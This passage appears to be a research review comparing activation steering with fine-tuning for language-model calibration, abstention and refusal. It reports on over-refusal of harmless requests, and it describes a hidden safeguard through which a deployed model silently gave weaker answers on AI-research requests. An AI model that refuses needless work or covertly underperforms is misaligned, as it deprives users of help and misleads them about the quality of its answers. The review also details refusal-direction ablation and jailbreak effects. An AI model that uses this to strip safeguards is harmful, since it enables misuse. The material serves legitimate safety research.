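| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Steering achieved about a fifth of DART's reduction in calibration error and made the answers worse. But ordinary LoRA, which uses no ambiguity directions, achieved 92% of DART's reduction and practically the same decision utility. The directions improved calibration a little further but lowered F1 somewhat. DART was also better calibrated than LoRA on multiple-choice questions, with little change in accuracy.

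The comparison also favoured LoRA and DART, which learned from 5,000 questions with their correct answers, while the steering vectors came from sentence pairs that contain no information about what the model gets right. Steering with the ambiguity directions did not consistently beat steering with 20 random directions. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of steering is weak, but a vector built from the model's own right and wrong answers might do better.

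### Can only training separate right from wrong?

Steering can't improve AUROC if it shifts confidence equally on every question. But networks are nonlinear, so the same vector can affect some questions more than others.

Nikas and colleagues tested this by applying standard adjustments, such as temperature scaling, to the confidence scores from every method. These adjustments correct the overall level of confidence but largely preserve the order of the scores, so any advantage that remains must come mostly from a better order or better answers. The gains in decision utility from LoRA and DART persisted across the models, but the gain from steering persisted in only one of the seven, Llama 3.3 70B. Steering can therefore do more than shift the overall level of confidence, but it rarely did so in this test.

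In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest evidence that training can improve how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. They kept Qwen3 14B's answers fixed and trained a second copy of the model to judge whether each answer was right. On TriviaQA, a filter based on the original model's own judgement let through 20.2% of the answers, of which 23.0% were wrong. The trained judge let through 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Per 100 questions, that is about 11 more right answers with no increase in wrong ones. Moving a threshold on the original model's scores would be very unlikely to achieve this, and new knowledge can't explain it because the answers were the same.

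Wu and colleagues found a similar improvement when the model had to judge itself. After the failure with random thresholds, they trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics with the same reward as RLCR. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.787 to 0.955 on a mathematics competition, though ordinary training for right answers had already raised it to 0.877. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, it rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The model had not trained on factual questions and still got only about 6% of them right, so this improvement came from its confidence rather than better answers.

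Some of this improvement may come from the model learning to state what it already represents. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the stated confidence of the model trained only for right answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of its answer tokens, however, separated them with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. On other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence did better, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

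Training doesn't guarantee a better separation. Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3 14B to answer or abstain, using four variants of the reward scheme and three runs of each. With only 504 training questions per run, they found no consistent gains. Steering can be selective if something else determines when to apply it, as in Ji and colleagues' experiment.

### Cost, control and new subjects

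| | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 50 questions for the confidence vector in Gemma | 5,000 questions for DART; 30,000 examples for RLEC |
| Preparation | Recording activations, then searching for a layer and strength | About 24 hours for each run by Jha and colleagues |
| Access | To the activations, every time the model runs | To the weights, during training only |
| Adjustment | Change the strength | Train again, unless the model follows a stated target |
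| Reversal | Stop adding the vector | Remove the LoRA weights or restore a saved copy |

A developer who trained only LoRA weights can remove them as easily as they could turn off steering, so the two methods differ less in reversibility than they seem to. Steering can also take a lot of compute to run, since the more effective version by Ji and colleagues needed ten sampled answers to each question.

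Both methods have difficulty with new subjects. Terven and colleagues' judge, trained on TriviaQA, scored worse on Natural Questions than a system that always abstains. The TruthRL version of Llama also scored worse than such a system on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, when it had no documents. It got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, which is a net loss under the reward used to train it. Vectors for verbal uncertainty did transfer between three sets of trivia questions, but those sets are much more alike than mathematics and obscure facts are.

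No published experiment appears to have measured abstention under both selective steering and reinforcement learning, using the same model and questions. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient model for this comparison, since both methods already exist for it. A fair test would give both methods the same labelled examples, set them to answer the same share of questions, and compare how many of those answers are right on familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

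## How does steering refusal compare with refusal that was trained in?

Steering can make a model refuse more or less, but it usually acts on a refusal mechanism that training has already built. Training is better at teaching a model which requests to refuse. A fixed steering vector that reduces needless refusals tends to weaken necessary ones too, and this often shows up only when someone disguises a harmful request.

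### How training leaves a refusal direction behind

Developers usually train refusal in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written refusals of harmful requests. Later stages compare or score whole replies and make the better ones more likely. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose developers published a copy after each stage. Before SFT, the model hardly refused anything, and ablating a difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After SFT, it refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, and ablation reduced its refusals. Ablation had a larger effect after the later stages, although the direction had barely changed. The stages differed in both data and methods, so the comparison can't show which difference made refusal easier to remove.

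Labunets traces the single direction to the first word of the refusals. Training on a refusal makes its first word more probable. At the last layer, this pushes the activation towards the list of numbers that the model uses to score that word:

push = vector of the first word − average of all word vectors, weighted by their current probabilities.

If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", the first term is the same whether the request concerns fraud or weapons. The pushes then largely point the same way, and one direction can come to account for most of the refusal.

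To measure how far a set of vectors spreads out, Labunets used its *stable rank*, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. For the first words themselves, this is simply

stable rank = 1 / share of the most common first word.

The stable rank is 1 if 80 refusals all begin with "I", and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 first words. On ordinary sets of harmful requests, the stable rank of the model's refusal activations was about 1 to 3.

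Labunets then tested whether more varied wording makes refusal harder to suppress. Separate copies of the model learned to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words depending on the copy. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all copies started from a similar refusal rate. With more varied openings, the refusal activations spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal.

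This evidence comes from one small model, and the tests ablated only one direction at a time. Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence. The link to the original training is also indirect, because Labunets simulated training steps on the finished model. A simulated step on refusals moved middle-layer activations along an axis with an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Still, the results suggest that the single refusal direction is partly a by-product of repetitive training text. A model that had learned to refuse in more varied words might not have a single direction that works so well.

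### Does an intervention survive further training?

Companies and users often fine-tune a model again after its release. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects an earlier intervention on refusal. They wrote the ablation into the weights of five models, which is possible because ablation is a linear operation. They then fine-tuned each model with either SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the replies. The SFT data consisted of general question-answer pairs, of which about 0.1% were refusals. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

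| Model | Original | After ablation | After ablation and SFT | After ablation and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, the ablation lost 69% of its effect under SFT and 2% under RLHF. The two runs used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to the training method. The SFT data contained refusals to imitate, whereas in the RLHF run the model could be rewarded only for replies it produced itself, and after ablation it seldom refused.

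A second intervention, which made answers shorter, supports the view that the content of the training data matters. The SFT data contained little that opposed short answers, and this intervention kept 73% of its effect on average. But two of the five models lost most or all of the effect, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

In every run, fine-tuning undid at most 0.79% of the change to the weights, even where refusal had returned completely. Refusal must therefore have returned through another mechanism, which could be old or new. This means a developer can't check whether an intervention still works by looking for it in the weights. Glass and colleagues suspect that ablating the same direction again would no longer suppress the recovered refusals, but they did not test this.

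Refusal that came from ordinary training held up well under the same SFT, with the average refusal rate in the five models without ablation rising from 90% to 94%. But this was an easy test, because the data included refusals. A fair comparison would use steering to give one model a behaviour and training to give another the same behaviour, then fine-tune both on data that opposes it. Glass and colleagues did not make that comparison. One practical advantage of steering applied while the model runs is that a developer can compute a fresh vector after every round of fine-tuning.

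### Steering away needless refusals

Steering seems well suited to reducing over-refusal, because the model can already answer and only needs to stop declining. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, aiming to make them answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They built the vectors from 256 training examples and also gave each method examples of harmful requests that the model should continue to refuse.

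Besides over-refusal, they checked general ability and whether the model still gave safe replies to plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. The table gives the results for difference in means, in percent, before and after steering.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
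| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

A developer who looked only at the first two columns would probably approve the change. General ability also mostly held up, with a significant loss in only one of the 20 combinations of model and method. But safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 19 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method. (The paper's text gives 35% to 55%, which is the same loss as a share of the starting value.)

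To find the reason, Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that part of the plot will therefore also affect harmful requests with a jailbreak. The plot is only a rough picture, since the activations have thousands of dimensions, but it fits the results.

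One of the five methods is designed to avoid the problem. It computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, removes from the first whatever it shares with the second, and ablates only what is left. This reduced the damage in most models. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, safe replies to plain harmful requests rose by 1 point, and safe replies under jailbreaks fell by 9 points instead of 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, safe replies under jailbreaks still fell by 25 points. The two directions were separated using ordinary requests, and evidently they don't stay separate when requests are disguised.

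### Steering away political refusals

A narrower kind of refusal might be easier to isolate. Some Chinese models decline questions about Chinese politics or answer them with official positions. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to remove this behaviour from the 80-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Next without affecting its refusal of harmful requests. They used another language model as a judge, because searching for words like "sorry" would miss replies that recite a government's position.

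They also changed how the direction is calculated. Difference in means treats every number in the activation alike, even one that varies a lot among ordinary prompts. Their method gives less weight to such numbers. Suppose the two groups differ by (2, 2), and among ordinary prompts the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. If the two numbers vary independently, and we ignore a small stabilising term, the method divides each difference by the variance of that number. The result is (0.5, 2), so the direction relies mainly on the second number, which varies less. The method also gives more weight to clear cases of refusal and compliance than to doubtful ones.

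The table shows the percentage of 340 political questions and 100 harmful requests that the models refused, before and after steering.

| Model | Method | Political questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | New method, varied examples | 92 → 24 | 99 → 99 |
| 80B | Difference in means, varied examples | 92 → 59 | 99 → 92 |
| 80B | Difference in means, examples about China only | 92 → 33 | 99 → 81 |
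| 4B, with written reasoning | New method, varied examples | 81 → 35 | 98 → 78 |
| 4B, without written reasoning | New method, varied examples | 89 → 33 | 99 → 55 |

The first row is the best evidence that steering can remove one kind of refusal and leave another intact. General ability stayed close to its original level on most tests. Scores fell from 96.7% to 96.1% on school mathematics and from 95.7% to 93.9% on programming. The exception was a set of engineering questions, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.7%.

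That row shows the best of eight settings tried on the large model, though, and the other seven left refusal of harmful requests at 81% to 92%. García-Ferrero and colleagues also considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable for the political questions, because some of them involve incitement or serious legal risk. At 24%, the steered model probably answered some questions that they thought it could rightly decline. They counted refusals but did not check whether the new answers were true. They also did not test harmful requests with jailbreaks, the test that exposed the damage in Goyal and Daumé's models.

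Refusal of harmful requests fell much more in the smaller models than in the large one. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one merges them. That is plausible, but the large model also has a different architecture, which could explain the difference.

Steering in the opposite direction increased refusals, but less selectively at higher rates. The unsteered model refused 25% of a set of questions about world politics. Reversing the vector's sign raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on general requests, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of general requests. When the researchers pushed for 100%, the model also refused most general requests. They suggest applying the vector only to certain prompts, as conditional steering does.

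### When vectors for other traits weaken refusal

A developer may also change refusal without meaning to. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026) used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They added these vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, with and without simple jailbreaks.

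The vectors raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually less than 15 points without a jailbreak but often more than 30 with one. Vectors for sycophancy and for a trait labelled "openness", apparently openness to experience, generally made the models comply more. Steering a model towards a taste for new ideas may therefore also make it answer more requests that it should refuse.

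A lower attack success rate isn't always an improvement. The judge sorted replies into safe, harmful and incomprehensible, so an attack also counts as failed if steering made the reply incomprehensible. Some vectors that lowered the success rate also made the model refuse harmless requests, as a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights did in Qwen models. Of the two traits compared on harmless requests, this one was more similar to refusal in activation space. Models may have learned to decline the kind of examples used to make that vector.

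Li and colleagues attribute the effects to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction strongly predicted the vector's effect on the success rate (r between −0.92 and −0.95 under one type of jailbreak). Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model easier to misuse. The smallest model showed no such relation (r = 0.15).

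This overlap seems to explain only part of the effect. Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from each vector before adding it, and in models above 3 billion parameters this reduced the average change in the success rate by only about 15% to 25%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, the average change under one type of jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

So the overlap predicts the damage much better than it accounts for it. One explanation is that refusal depends on several directions. A vector that opposes one may tend to oppose the others too, and subtracting only one leaves the rest in place. Li and colleagues also point out that later layers could turn what remains of the vector back into a signal against refusal. Either way, correcting the vector isn't enough, and developers need to retest the refusals of any steered model, including under jailbreaks,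 even if the vector was meant to change something else.

Training has this problem too. Glass and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning made models less safe without the users intending it.

### Building the signal into the weights

The studies of over-refusal suggest that jailbreaks work partly by making a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations. *Activation consistency training* is meant to correct this by changing the model's weights so that a disguised request produces the same activations as its plain version. Since the model already refuses the plain version, it should then refuse the disguised one too.

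Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied this to five models that reason in writing before they answer. The two requests may have no words in common, so the researchers compared activations only on the last few tokens before the reply, which come from the chat format and are the same in both prompts. The training minimises

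loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖new activation on the disguised request − original activation on the plain request‖².

If the plain request gives activations of (3, 1) and the disguised one gives (1.5, 2), the squared distance is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, and training changes the weights to bring it towards zero. The target is the model's own internal response to the plain request, so no one has to write a refusal or specify a direction. About 100 pairs of requests per model were enough, along with 100 harmless prompts on which the activations had to stay the same.

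A model can also be trained on outputs, so that it learns to answer a disguised request as it would have answered the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared this with training on activations and found that training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the models refused harmless requests.

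In the reasoning models, training on activations protected more reliably than training on outputs. It reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks to 4% or less in four of the five models. Shah and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attacks succeeded nearly every time against the original models, but almost never against three of the models trained on activations. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed within a few points of the originals, and were slightly lower after training on activations.

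The difference may come from when each method acts. Training on outputs teaches the model to reason carefully and then refuse, so if the reasoning goes wrong, the refusal may not follow. Training on activations changes the model's state before the reasoning begins. In line with this, the models trained on activations still tended to refuse when their written reasoning favoured complying, whereas those trained on outputs often complied.

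Shah and colleagues then made the most direct comparison of the two approaches by recovering a steering vector from the trained model. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations on the shared tokens. In Qwen3 8B, adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply again. At the highest strength, each model behaved almost as the other had without steering.

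Much of what training added was therefore a shift along one direction, which steering could imitate. But steering was less selective. With steering, the original model refused almost no harmless prompts at moderate strengths, but about 21% of them at the strength that made it refuse almost all jailbreaks. Unlike a fixed vector, the trained weights can produce the shift mainly for disguised harmful requests.

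The result also shows that the two approaches share a weakness, since anyone who can change the activations can remove the trained-in defence too. Shah and colleagues did not test whether the defence survives further fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether its signal would last longer than the edits Glass and colleagues studied.

### An unseen limit in Claude Fable 5

In all these studies, researchers knew when a model was being steered. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that could weaken some answers without any notice to the user. The model has the same weights as the restricted model Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for general use. When a request touched on dangerous areas of cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

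Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but less well. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said the safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first version of the safeguards went into use, but the card doesn't say which of the three methods it relied on, so it isn't certain that any user received a steered answer.

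Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems with weaker safeguards. Its revised system card says that the restriction covers work such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, and should leave most AI research unaffected. The card also says that early prototypes of the restriction made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase this distress.

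Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of the complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Others objected to the restriction, hidden or not. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that such limits would slow down science, including work on cancer and Alzheimer's.

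By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and announced a change. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The change addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's or Neyshabur's about the restriction.

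Anthropic hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The company later called hiding the limit the wrong trade-off, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the visible version.

An open refusal and an unseen limit may withhold the same help. But a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or go to another tool, while one who gets a weakened answer will probably take it for the model's best attempt and may build on it. That user also can't report a false alarm, because nothing shows that there was one. Abstention and hedging give the user a reason to be careful, which an unseen limit does not. If the weakened answer sounds as sure as a normal one, the model's stated confidence becomes less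 reliable on those requests. Knowing about the limit also makes users doubt answers it never affected. A rate of 0.03% is three requests in 10,000, but someone who knows about the limit and gets a poor answer about training a model can't tell whether theirs was one of the three.
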